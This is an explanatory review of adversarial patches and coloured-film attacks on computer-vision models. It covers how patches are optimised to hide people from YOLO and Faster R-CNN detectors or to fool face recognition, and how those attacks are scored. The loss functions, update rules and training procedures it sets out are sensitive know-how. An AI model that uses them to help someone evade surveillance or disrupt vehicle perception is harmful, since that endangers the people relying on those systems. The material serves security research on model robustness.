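# Natural-looking adversarial patches and coloured-film attacks on computer vision

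## What adversarial patches and coloured films are, and how they are judged

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, confined to one area of a scene, that makes a computer-vision model fail. The attacker finds the pattern by optimisation, using a program that repeatedly makes small changes to worsen the model's performance. If the attacker doesn't constrain its appearance, the result is a *noise patch*, usually a garish tangle of colours. A similar search produces a *naturalistic patch*, which must also look like an ordinary picture, print or fabric. In a *coloured-film attack*, the attacker leaves the scene unchanged and puts a tinted transparent film in front of the lens, which shifts the colour of the whole image. Researchers build these attacks to learn how surveillance cameras and self-driving cars might fail, and much of their work examines how much less effective an attack becomes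 when it must also escape notice.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes a whole image and returns a single label, such as "banana", with a confidence score. An object detector draws a box around each object in the image and labels each one.

Much of the work on hiding people targets YOLO, a family of object detectors introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015). The network divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several boxes and, for each box, a confidence that it contains an object, which later papers call *objectness*. It also predicts class probabilities for each cell, which are the chances that an object there, if there is one, is a person, a bicycle or a dog, for example. Multiplying a box's objectness by the probability of "person" gives its score for that class. In YOLOv2, a later version, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and has five boxes, so a 416 ×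 416 pixel image produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes.

The detector discards nearly all of these boxes in two steps, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. First, it drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Then, wherever the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the most confident one and deletes the rest. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

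So a patch can hide a person just by pushing the score of every box on that person below the threshold, without erasing anything from the network's calculations.

### The patches of 2017 and 2019

The first printed patches attacked classifiers. Most earlier attacks had changed an image's pixels by invisible amounts, which is hard to do to a physical scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead replaced a small region of the image with a visible patch. The VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was printed as a sticker and placed beside the banana, the classifier's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. The same sticker worked against many backgrounds, so the attacker didn't need to know the scene in advance.

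As a control, Brown and colleagues inserted a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the patch at producing the answer "toaster". Their explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to an image that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected that a detector, by contrast, would report a toaster where the patch lay and still find everything else.

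They also disguised the patch by making it resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. But they doubted that an attacker would always need a disguise, since many systems run with nobody checking each input, and people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

To hide a person from a detector, the attacker has to train the patch against that detector. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) did this with a cardboard patch about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. They trained patches to lower the class score for "person", the objectness score, or the product of the two. They then pasted the patches into photographs digitally and counted how many of YOLOv2's original detections of people remained. With a square of random noise, 87.14% remained, compared with 77.58% for the patch trained on class score, 39.31%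 for the one trained on the product, and 26.46% for the one trained on objectness. Attacking the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one patch trained on both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, which is also a class the detector knows. Printed patches also worked "quite well" on video, though mostly when the holder kept them in the right position.

### How to make a patch

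The procedure Thys and colleagues used in 2019 is still the common one. They started with a patch of random pixels and ran YOLOv2 on photographs from INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian images, to locate the people. They then pasted the patch onto each person, ran the detector again and took the highest objectness score in the image as the loss. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they used backpropagation to compute how each pixel of the patch affected the loss, changed every pixel slightly to reduce it, and repeated the cycle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) fits attacks on detection, tracking and face recognition into the same loop, changing only the task and the method of pasting.

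A patch that has trained in one fixed pose tends to fail when the camera moves. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. At every step the program draws random changes of the kind a camera will introduce, and it optimises the average result over all of them. In the form that Brown and colleagues used, the patch $\hat{p}$ is

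$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way, resized it, added noise and varied brightness and contrast. Athalye and colleagues applied the idea to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. In their experience, an object needs a larger visible change to remain adversarial under a wider range of transformations.

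Most recipes add a second term to the loss, *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{\Delta_{\text{right}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{below}}^2}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the differences in value between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. Total variation is zero for a plain grey square and high for a fine checkerboard, so minimising it favours smooth colour transitions. A companion term, the non-printability score, favours colours that a printer can reproduce. Neither makes a patch look like anything in particular. They also seem to do little to widen the range of positions from which a patch works. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D models and moved a virtual camera around fixed patches. A version of EOT that accounts for viewing geometry widened that range, while total variation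 mainly changed smoothness. *AdvScene* also compared printed patches with the ordinary digital test, in which software pastes a flat patch into a picture. Seen close up and at a slant, the printed patch almost never succeeded, yet the pasted one could still show a high success rate.

All this assumes that the attacker can look inside the model, which is called the *white-box* setting. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can instead query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that lower its confidence, or train a patch on their own model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the model under attack. Brown and colleagues measured transfer by training on four classifiers and testing on a fifth, and found that a reliable patch had to be much larger than the smallest white-box patches. Thys and colleagues reported that their patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN,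 a detector with a quite different architecture.

### Average precision and attack success rate

The two most commonly used scores are average precision and attack success rate. *Average precision* (AP) runs from 0 to 100, and a lower AP under attack means a stronger attack. Many papers report mAP, the mean AP over all object classes, which equals AP when "person" is the only class. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked images that a classifier gets wrong. For a detector, it is often the share of objects that no longer have a valid box.

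Suppose a set of photographs contains four people, A to D, all wearing a patch, and the detector returns three boxes. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a person's true box is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of people found so far.

| Confidence | Where the box lies | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
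| 0.9 | on A | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | on the upper part of B, IoU 0.4 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | on C | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using at each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. Here the precision is 1.00 for the first quarter of the recall axis, 0.67 for the second and 0 for the rest. The AP is therefore 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.417, or 41.7 as a percentage. Two of the four people lack a valid box, so the attack success rate is 50%.

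Both scores count Person B as hidden, although the detector has drawn a box on B's upper body and a car relying on the detector would presumably still brake. Cao and colleagues object to both measures for this reason, and count a person as hidden only when no box touches them. By that standard, the patch has hidden only D. AP can also rise when a patch hides more people. If the stray box on B disappeared, B would be completely hidden, yet AP would rise to 50 because the detector would make fewer false detections.

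AP also depends on how it is calculated. An older convention samples the curve at 11 points, which turns the 41.7 above into 45.5. As *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains, another common convention averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes count for less. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses that convention, and its test places the patch on each person with a probability of only one half. AP figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking patches. A patch from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) cut the newer YOLOv9's AP to 6.95 on INRIA, which is good evidence that recent detectors remain vulnerable, but little evidence of whether that patch is stronger than an older one tested under other rules.

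Thys and colleagues, and many after them, treat the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the truth, so clean AP is 100 by construction. A person the detector missed in the clean photograph therefore cannot count as a success for the patch. But 100 does not mean that the detector was perfect, and even an unoptimised patch can cause some of the fall from 100. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, by Hu, Kung and colleagues, tested patches made with an image generator and included a plain grey patch as a control. The grey patch lowered YOLOv2's AP to 72.66 just by covering part of each person, while the 2019 noise patch lowered it to 2.13. On Faster R-CNN the grey patch gave 61.54 and the noise patch 39.41, so the noise patch did transfer but lost much of its advantage. For a patch of that size, the fairer baseline is around 60 or 70.

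Classifier studies face the same problem and handle it by choosing which images to test. Hu and Shi (2022) introduced the coloured-film attack in *Adversarial Color Film* and ran their digital test only on images the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

### Where the attack sits, and who might notice

An adversarial patch is attached to an object or worn by a person, so it can be carried past any number of cameras. It changes only the part of the image it covers. A coloured film is placed over the camera lens, which the attacker has to reach. It changes the colour of the whole image but leaves the objects in the scene as they were. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds a third location, the space between the object and the camera, where attackers use projectors and laser pointers.

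The choice between a patch and a film affects who is in a position to notice the attack. A passer-by sees a patterned shirt at full size and close range, but has little reason to inspect a camera lens. To someone watching the video, the shirt may be only a few dozen pixels across, whereas a film tints every frame. Hu and Shi compare their images to photographs taken on a hazy day or out of focus, and concede that the images may look less stealthy than those from two rival attacks, one using stickers and the other a laser beam. An attack can also be visible only in the video. Wei and colleagues describe one that modulates the light falling on an object in a way people on the spot cannot see, but that leaves stripes across the image because many cameras record different parts of the picture at different times.

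The remaining observer is software that searches each image for patches and masks them before the detector runs. Whether a person would see a dog or static in the pattern may make little difference to whether the software finds it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports experiments in which success at finding patches proved an inadequate basis for comparing defences, and relies on AP and attack success rate instead.

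"Stealth" has no single measure. Most studies that claim it have only asked people to look at pictures, and they have asked different questions. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 participants judged images one at a time as natural or not, and chose "natural and realistic" for the 2017 type of patch 19% of the time. For *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 participants scored painted cars from 1 to 10. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found five papers with human experiments, all following very different schemes. For the 2024 version of their survey, Wei and colleagues had 30 people rate stealth and attractiveness separately on five-point scales, which were then rescaled to 0.2 to 1. The 2019 noise patch scored about 0.25 on both. A patch of insulating aerogel, made to hide people from thermal cameras, scored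 1 for stealth and 0.25 for attractiveness.

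## Arguments that a natural look must weaken an attack

Hu and colleagues argue that a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength is inevitable because detectors have learned during training to ignore most of what occurs naturally. *CNCA* (2024), which generates camouflage for cars, also calls the trade-off inevitable, but because the more natural the pattern has to look, the smaller the space the optimiser can search. Both reasons are partly right, but neither makes the trade-off inevitable for a patch that has to fool a model its maker can't inspect.

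### Fewer patches to choose from

Let $P$ be the set of all patches of a given size, $N$ the natural-looking ones among them, and $\mathrm{AP}(p)$ the detector's average precision under patch $p$. Since $N$ is a subset of $P$,

$$\min_{p \in N} \mathrm{AP}(p) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in P} \mathrm{AP}(p)$$

and the strongest natural patch can at best equal the strongest patch overall. Here are four invented candidates, for an attacker who trains on detector A and wants to get past a camera that runs detector B.

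| Candidate | Looks natural? | AP on A | AP on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static 1 | no | 5 | 50 |
| Static 2 | no | 30 | 25 |
| Dog | yes | 15 | 40 |
| Beach | yes | 45 | 55 |

The best patch on A is Static 1, at 5. Without the two static patches, the best is the dog, at 15. Removing rows from the table can't lower the minimum, whatever the numbers are, but it may leave the minimum unchanged if the strongest patch already looks natural. Requiring a natural look therefore can't strengthen the best attack, but the inequality doesn't determine how much weaker the attack becomes, if at all.

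The two spaces do differ greatly in size. Hu and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a *latent code*, a list of 120 numbers, into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. A noise patch of that size has 49,152 independent colour values. They also clip each number in the code to between −τ and τ. Raising τ only adds pictures, so the lowest AP an attack can reach can only fall or stay the same. But their default τ is 50, while the generator was trained on codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, where nearly every number lies between −3 and 3. The default therefore allows codes far outside the range used in training, so a picture from the generator isn't necessarily natural.

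The inequality compares the best possible patches, which nobody has, and an optimiser can get stuck on a weaker one. In the table, a pixel search that stopped at Static 2 would return 30, which is worse than the dog's result.

Hu and colleagues' search sometimes missed a better patch. They trained patches under six kinds of simulated disturbance, such as blur or creases, and compared each with a patch trained under none. For five of the six, the patch trained without disturbance was the stronger attack even when the disturbance was applied. Under blur, it lowered AP to 12.92, while the patch trained on blur lowered it to 15.07. The researchers suspect that the generator's latent space is "too limited" to hold a patch that survives everything. That may explain why neither patch got AP below 60 when all six disturbances were applied at once. It can't explain the five results with a single disturbance,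 because the better patch came from the same generator and was therefore in its latent space.

### A model the attacker cannot see

The inequality also holds for detector B, where Static 2 is the best patch. But the attacker can't see column B and has to choose by column A, which means taking Static 1, which scores 50 on B, or the dog, which scores 40. So whether a natural look helps or hurts transfer depends on whether the rankings from different models agree more for natural pictures than for static, which only experiments can show.

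The best evidence that a natural-looking patch can transfer better to other models comes from face recognition. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) put patches on the frame of a pair of glasses. They optimised either the pixels directly or the latent code of a generator trained on faces, which gave a face-like patch. In one test, they trained both kinds of patch on a model called ArcFace to help the wearer avoid recognition. The pixel patch fooled ArcFace every time and a second model, CosFace, 29.75% of the time. The face-like patch fooled ArcFace 99.75% of the time and CosFace 61.00% of the time. On Face++, a commercial system, the success rate was 16.25% for the pixel patch and 79.75% for the face-like one. The near-tie on ArcFace is only weak evidence that the constraint did not weaken the attack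 there, because both success rates were at or near 100%.

Xiao and colleagues also widened the pixel search in steps by raising the largest change allowed to any pixel. Success on unseen models rose until this limit reached about 40 on a scale of 255, then fell. Above that limit, the extra freedom mostly produced patterns that exploited quirks of ArcFace.

A natural look alone did not produce the gain. When Xiao and colleagues used a generator trained on cars in an impersonation test, the patch still fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time, but it fooled CosFace only 9.5% of the time, compared with 58.25% for the face generator. Face-like features carried over between models because every face recogniser has to use them. A dog on a shirt has no such connection to detecting people, and a picture of a person, which does, would presumably give the detector a person to find. Even the face generator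 gave no consistent gain over a pixel search that started from the target's face when the impersonation patches were trained on a third model, FaceNet.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) offers a general explanation. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. The boundaries of different classifiers tend to lie in similar places within that region but diverge outside it, where natural images do little to constrain them. An ordinary attack drifts out of the region as it proceeds, and can end up crossing only the boundary of the attacker's own model. Liu and colleagues counter the drift by filtering the image at every step before the attacker's model processes it, and this improved transfer for ten existing attacks in 28 configurations. However, these attacks made faint changes to whole images, and the filter can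 be as simple as resizing. The method also learns a better starting point by testing it on variants of the attacker's model, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone.

Other work points the opposite way. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that moving an image away from its original distribution improves transfer, because all models perform poorly there. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes a similar finding, that adversarial examples from sparse regions of the training data are more likely to fool several models trained on that data. The conflict is partly only apparent, because a rare picture can still be natural, and an attack that aims for a particular wrong label moves the image towards real pictures of something else. For attacks that aim for any wrong label,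 the two accounts still imply opposite strategies. Theory hasn't settled the question. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), a geometric account of why adversarial examples exist, lists transfer between models as its main open problem.

Results for detectors are mixed, as the toy table allows. In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained noise patches and pictures of dogs on each of seven detectors in turn. The noise patch was always stronger against the detector used for training, but for three of the seven training detectors, the dog picture was stronger on average against the other six.

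### What detectors have learned to ignore

Hu and colleagues argue that a patch becomes less effective as it becomes more natural. An adversarial patch exploits distortions that strongly affect a detector's output but shouldn't. Training on a large dataset makes the detector insensitive to most naturally occurring distortions, and a more natural patch more closely resembles those distortions.

One kind of evidence against this argument is a patch that still looks natural to people but does far more damage than an ordinary picture, and Miao and colleagues report such a case. Before optimisation, their generated picture of a dog left YOLOv2 with an AP of 67.52, a small effect for something that covers part of the body. After optimisation, the dog lowered AP to 37.60. So the detector does seem to disregard a typical dog picture, but an attacker looks for an atypical one. Miao and colleagues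 suppose that every category of picture contains a region where people recognise the object and detectors fail, which is a broad claim to base on the two objects they tried, dogs and trees.

A defender of the argument could reply that the optimised dog is outside the range of natural variation in ways people don't notice. That may well be true, but then "natural" no longer means "looks natural to people", and the argument is no longer about stealth.

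Real photographs that fool a model would be harder to dismiss, since nobody has optimised their pixels. In a *copy/paste attack*, the attacker inserts one natural image into another to cause a misclassification. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) relied on people to spot promising objects, and *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) used a program instead. When pasted at random positions in random pictures of the source class, 3,451 of the 50,000 natural images in the 2022 paper's attacks (6.9%) produced the intended wrong label at least half the time. The program had selected these images as candidates, so the rate for randomly chosen photographs is presumably lower.

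These results show that classifiers don't reliably ignore natural pictures. They are also consistent with the weaker claim that natural pictures are less effective. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) found that copy/paste attacks are harder between dissimilar classes and reports no known attack of this kind that works on every class, whereas synthetic attacks often work between arbitrary pairs of classes. This evidence is only loosely relevant to hiding a person from a detector, because a detector, unlike a classifier, can report both the pasted object and the original one.

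### Searching more of the natural pictures

*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) agrees that naturalness constraints shrink the search, but attributes much of the lost strength to choices that earlier methods made in advance. Some methods fixed a style, such as cartoon, some stayed close to one chosen picture, and those with image generators fixed a category, often "dog". Each choice rules out natural pictures that might have worked. In the toy table, an attacker limited to beaches gets an AP of 45 on detector A, while the equally natural dog would have given 15.

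Their remedy uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. The prompt starts as "A high quality image of a dog". The program alternates between changing the numbers that represent the word "dog" inside the model and changing the noise, so the picture can move from one category to another.

With YOLOv3 as the detector and patches of 256 × 256 pixels, the fixed prompt "dog" gave an AP of 56.53 and the adjustable prompt gave 22.87. Much of that gap came from the small patch size, since keeping "dog" fixed at 512 × 512 gave 24.24. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model working better at the larger size. They give no result for the adjustable prompt at that size, which would separate the effect of patch size from that of fixing the category. The choice of prompt still mattered a great deal at 512 × 512, where an astronaut riding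 a horse gave 25.35 and a field of sunflowers gave 60.11, so fixing the category weakens the attack mainly when the attacker chooses a poor prompt.

Formal support comes from classifiers. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, describe the images an attacker may use as a probability distribution $q(x) \propto e^{-\beta D(x,\mu)}$, where $D$ is the distance from a central image $\mu$ and a larger $\beta$ means a tighter cluster. Let $p$ be the distribution of images that fool the classifier. The mismatch between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, changes with $\beta$ as

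$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D]$$

This is positive whenever the fooling images lie farther from the centre, on average, than the permitted ones. In that case, loosening the cluster brings the permitted images closer to the fooling ones.

Zhang and colleagues replaced a single picture, such as one of a particular corgi, with a distribution over the same subject in many poses and places. White-box success rose from 59.23% to 97.82%, and people also rated the results as more faithful to the original. The trade-off returned when they chose among the finished images. Picking those with the highest confidence in the wrong label improved transfer but lowered the human ratings. The theorem also implies that tightening the cluster moves it away from the fooling images, which is the subset argument in probabilistic form. A wider search can recover strength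 lost in a narrow one, but it can't produce a patch stronger than the best patch overall. It may also include pictures that nobody would call natural, since the adjusted numbers for "dog" need not correspond to any word.

### A film has four numbers

A coloured film has far fewer adjustable values than a patch. Hu and Shi describe a film by red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 and one of four opacities, which gives 256 × 256 × 256 × 4 = 67,108,864 possible films, or 26 bits. A film alters every pixel, while a patch alters only the area it covers, so neither set of attacks contains the other and the subset argument can't show which is stronger.

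The argument does apply among films, where a search should find an attack nearly as strong as the best possible one. Hu and Shi use a genetic algorithm, which keeps, mixes and randomly alters the most promising candidates. In one test they ran 100 candidates for 100 rounds, at most 10,000 trials. Neighbouring colours are almost indistinguishable, so even a coarse grid would come close to trying every film. If a search finds no film that fools the classifier on some image, probably none exists.

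Stealth also costs a film strength more directly than it costs a patch. If the software blends film and picture in the ordinary way, a pixel of value $x$ under a film of colour $c$ and opacity $I$ becomes

$$x' = (1-I)\,x + I\,c$$

A film of colour $c$ and opacity $I$ changes a pixel $x$ by $I(c-x)$, so halving the opacity halves the change at every pixel. Hu and Shi's success rate fell at every step as they lowered the opacity. A film that has to be fainter to look natural is therefore weaker, whereas a patch can become more natural while keeping all its contrast. The film's attacker can still choose the colour, and might prefer a plausible haze to a more damaging magenta.

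Tints also challenge the idea that training teaches models to ignore natural variation. Daylight, lamps and haze often tint photographs, yet a pure blue film made a classifier label a mud turtle as a jellyfish. Hu and Shi trace this error to the training set, where most jellyfish appear against blue. The model had learned to use the colour because it went with the label in those photographs. After they retrained a classifier on tinted pictures of every class, it labelled more than 95% of such pictures correctly. Models can therefore learn to ignore a tint, but training on a large collection of ordinary photographs was not enough.

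## Digital tests of patches made from reference pictures and GANs

Digital tests give some estimates of how much weaker a patch becomes when it has to look natural. Researchers made these patches either by optimising the pixels directly while keeping the patch close to an existing picture, or by searching among the pictures that an image generator can produce.

### Patches held close to a chosen picture

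Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, set a fixed limit on how far each pixel may move from a chosen picture $I$. After every update $\Delta\delta$ to the pattern $\delta$, their method, UPC, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\delta + \Delta\delta,\; I - \epsilon),\; I + \epsilon\big)$$

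If $\epsilon$ were 30 on a 0 to 255 scale, a pixel starting at 120 could end anywhere from 90 to 150, so the original picture would stay recognisable.

The target was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. UPC first reduces the number of good proposals, then also attacks the classification and the boxes. Huang and colleagues tested it on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes, each with 18 cameras and three levels of light, which gave 1,080 images for each arrangement of patterns. Their score is the share of images in which the detector still recognises a person, wherever it draws the box.

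One version of Faster R-CNN recognised a standing person in 98% of images without any pattern, but in only 7% with optimised patterns on eight areas of clothing. When ordinary pictures covered the same areas, it recognised the person in 96% of images, which rules out the possibility that busy clothing alone confused the detector. Eight patterns cover a lot of the body, however, and with three the detector still recognised 39% of the standing figures. Even with eight, it recognised 46% of the seated figures, whose clothes were partly hidden.

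Noise patches in the style of Thys and colleagues left 77% of the standing figures recognisable in the same test. UPC left fewer recognisable, but most of its lead came from simulating stretched cloth during training. Without that simulation, it left 66% recognisable. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that a picture-like pattern is stronger than noise.

*Legitimate Adversarial Patches* (2021) also aimed to deceive both people and detectors. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, the method trains an initial patch and then turns it into the final one in a second stage. Detectors usually rescale a photograph to a square before processing it, which can weaken a patch. Other methods tend to ignore this problem, but this one scales the patch together with the image during training.

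Two later methods replaced UPC's fixed limit with a penalty. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, started from works of art, and Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, used pictures such as a dog. Both minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{det}} + \beta L_{\text{sim}} + \gamma L_{\text{TV}}$$

The first term measures how confidently the detector finds people, and the last is total variation. The middle term rewards resemblance to the chosen picture $N$. In DAP it is

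$$L_{\text{sim}} = -\left(\frac{\sum_i P_i N_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i N_i^2}}\right)^2$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the pixel values of patch and picture. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when one image is simply a brighter or darker copy of the other. AdvART's printed formula squares the whole term, including the minus sign, so minimising it would push the patch away from the picture. This is presumably a slip, since the finished patches do resemble their pictures.

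A penalty doesn't guarantee any resemblance to the picture, because the optimiser can depart from it wherever this helps against the detector more than it adds to the penalty. It is also easy to get a high cosine similarity, because pixel values are never negative. If a picture's pixels run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a plain grey square has a cosine similarity to it of $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.93$. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a patch looks like the picture.

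The AdvART patches did score well on a stricter measure, structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. One patch scored 0.95 against its artwork and lowered the AP of YOLOv4tiny, a smaller and faster version of YOLOv4, to 8.81. When Guesmi and colleagues penalised squared pixel differences instead of using cosine similarity, the patch resembled the artwork less, at 0.88, and was a weaker attack, with an AP of about 14. Patches based on four other artworks lowered the AP to between 9.85 and 15.14.

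For DAP, Guesmi and colleagues also trained a patch without the similarity term. It turned into conspicuous noise and lowered YOLOv3tiny's AP to 2.54, compared with 6.54 for the dog-like patch. Since only one term of the loss changed, this four-point difference is a cleaner estimate of how much resemblance weakens the attack than a comparison between two methods. The result depends heavily on the reference picture, though, with an AP of 18.43 for a bicycle and 42.67 for a cat.

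### Searching inside an image generator

Hu and colleagues optimised the input to a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of the pixels. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed. It can turn almost any input of the kind used in training, called a latent code, into a plausible picture.

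Their main generator was BigGAN, which takes a latent code $z$ and a picture category as inputs. They fixed the category at "dog" and searched only over $z$. The search began with a random code of 120 numbers, which the generator $G$ turned into the first patch, $P = G(z)$.

The next steps are much the same as for a noise patch. The program pastes the picture onto the clothing of the people in the training photographs, at 20% of the size of each person's box, runs the detector and computes the detection loss

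$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \left[D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\, D^{\,j}_{\text{cls}}(I'_i)\right]$$

Here $I'_i$ is the $i$-th altered photograph in a batch of $N$, usually eight. For each candidate box $j$, $D_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness and $D_{\text{cls}}$ the probability of "person". If the strongest box in a photograph has an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8, that photograph contributes 0.72. Weaker boxes do not affect the loss until the strongest one falls below them.

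The total loss adds a little total variation to keep the picture smooth:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{det}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{TV}}$$

The program then works out how each number in the code affects this loss. Backpropagation first runs through the detector to the patch, as it does for a noise patch, and then continues through the generator:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_p}\,\frac{\partial P_p}{\partial z_k}$$

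The sum runs over all 49,152 colour values in the patch. A noise-patch attack would change each value separately, but here the values can change only together, in the 120 ways the code allows. For an ordinary code, these changes are things like a different pose or background.

Finally, the program takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient and clips every number in the code to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$:

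$$z \leftarrow \min\big(\max(z - \eta \nabla L_{\text{total}},\, -\tau),\, \tau\big)$$

Hu and colleagues print a plus sign before $\eta$, but they are minimising the loss, so the step has to be a subtraction. The cycle repeats for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training photographs). Neither the generator nor the detector changes.

### What keeps a generated patch natural

Hu and colleagues describe $\tau$ as the control for trading realism against attack strength, but their default of 50 is too loose to keep the code in its usual range. The small update steps don't keep it there either. With 614 training photographs in batches of eight, 1,000 epochs take about 77,000 updates. At roughly 0.01 per update, a number in the code could go from 3 to 50 in about 4,700 updates.

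The remaining influences are weaker. The search starts from an ordinary code, the category stays fixed at "dog", and total variation discourages harsh detail. The researchers also made choices by eye, leaving simulated blur and occlusion out of their other experiments because training with them often produced unrealistic patches.

None of this guarantees a natural-looking patch, and other groups have had trouble with similar methods. AdvART tried the GAN method from several starting codes, and some of them produced unrealistic patterns. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) used BigGAN to generate a daisy, but the patch was completely black after 7,000 epochs. They fixed this by randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast and adding noise during training, and the background then looked like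 a field.

A lower threshold makes the patches look more natural but weakens the attack. The DAP team retrained GAN patches against YOLOv3tiny with $\tau$ at 1 and at 100. The patch made with $\tau = 1$ looked more natural and lowered AP to 23.43, while the one made with $\tau = 100$ looked unrealistic and lowered it to 13.21. When training included noise, rotation and creases, the figures were 29.82 and 21.53. Clipping the code tightly enough to make the patch look more natural therefore left AP about eight to ten points higher. Hu and colleagues reached 10.02 on the same detector with a threshold between those two, which suggests that differences between runs or implementations can be large relative to this effect.

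### Scores on the INRIA photographs

Hu and colleagues tested their patches on the 288 test photographs in INRIA. The table gives each detector's AP under six patches. Hu and colleagues trained each GAN patch on the detector in its row, while Thys and colleagues had trained the noise patch only on YOLOv2. The AdvART and DAP figures come from later tests by Guesmi's two teams.

| Detector | Grey square | Noise patch | GAN patch | UPC | AdvART | DAP |
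| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 48.62 | 20.8 | 19.51 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 54.40 | 15.82 | 32.63 |
| YOLOv3tiny | 67.52 | 8.74 | 10.02 | 63.82 | 34.93 | 6.54 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 64.21 | 17.7 | 24.65 |
| YOLOv4tiny | 64.74 | 3.25 | 8.67 | 57.93 | 8.81 | 16.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 39.41 | 42.47 | 61.87 | – | 19.19 |

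The noise patch lowers AP more than the GAN patch on all six detectors, even though on five of them only the GAN patch was trained on the detector under attack. On YOLOv4, for example, the noise patch lowers AP to 12.89 and the GAN patch to 22.63. The gap ranges from 1.3 points on YOLOv3tiny to 12.4 on YOLOv3 and averages about 7. A noise patch trained separately on each detector should do better still, so these gaps probably understate how much effectiveness an attacker with full access to the detector loses by using a natural-looking patch.

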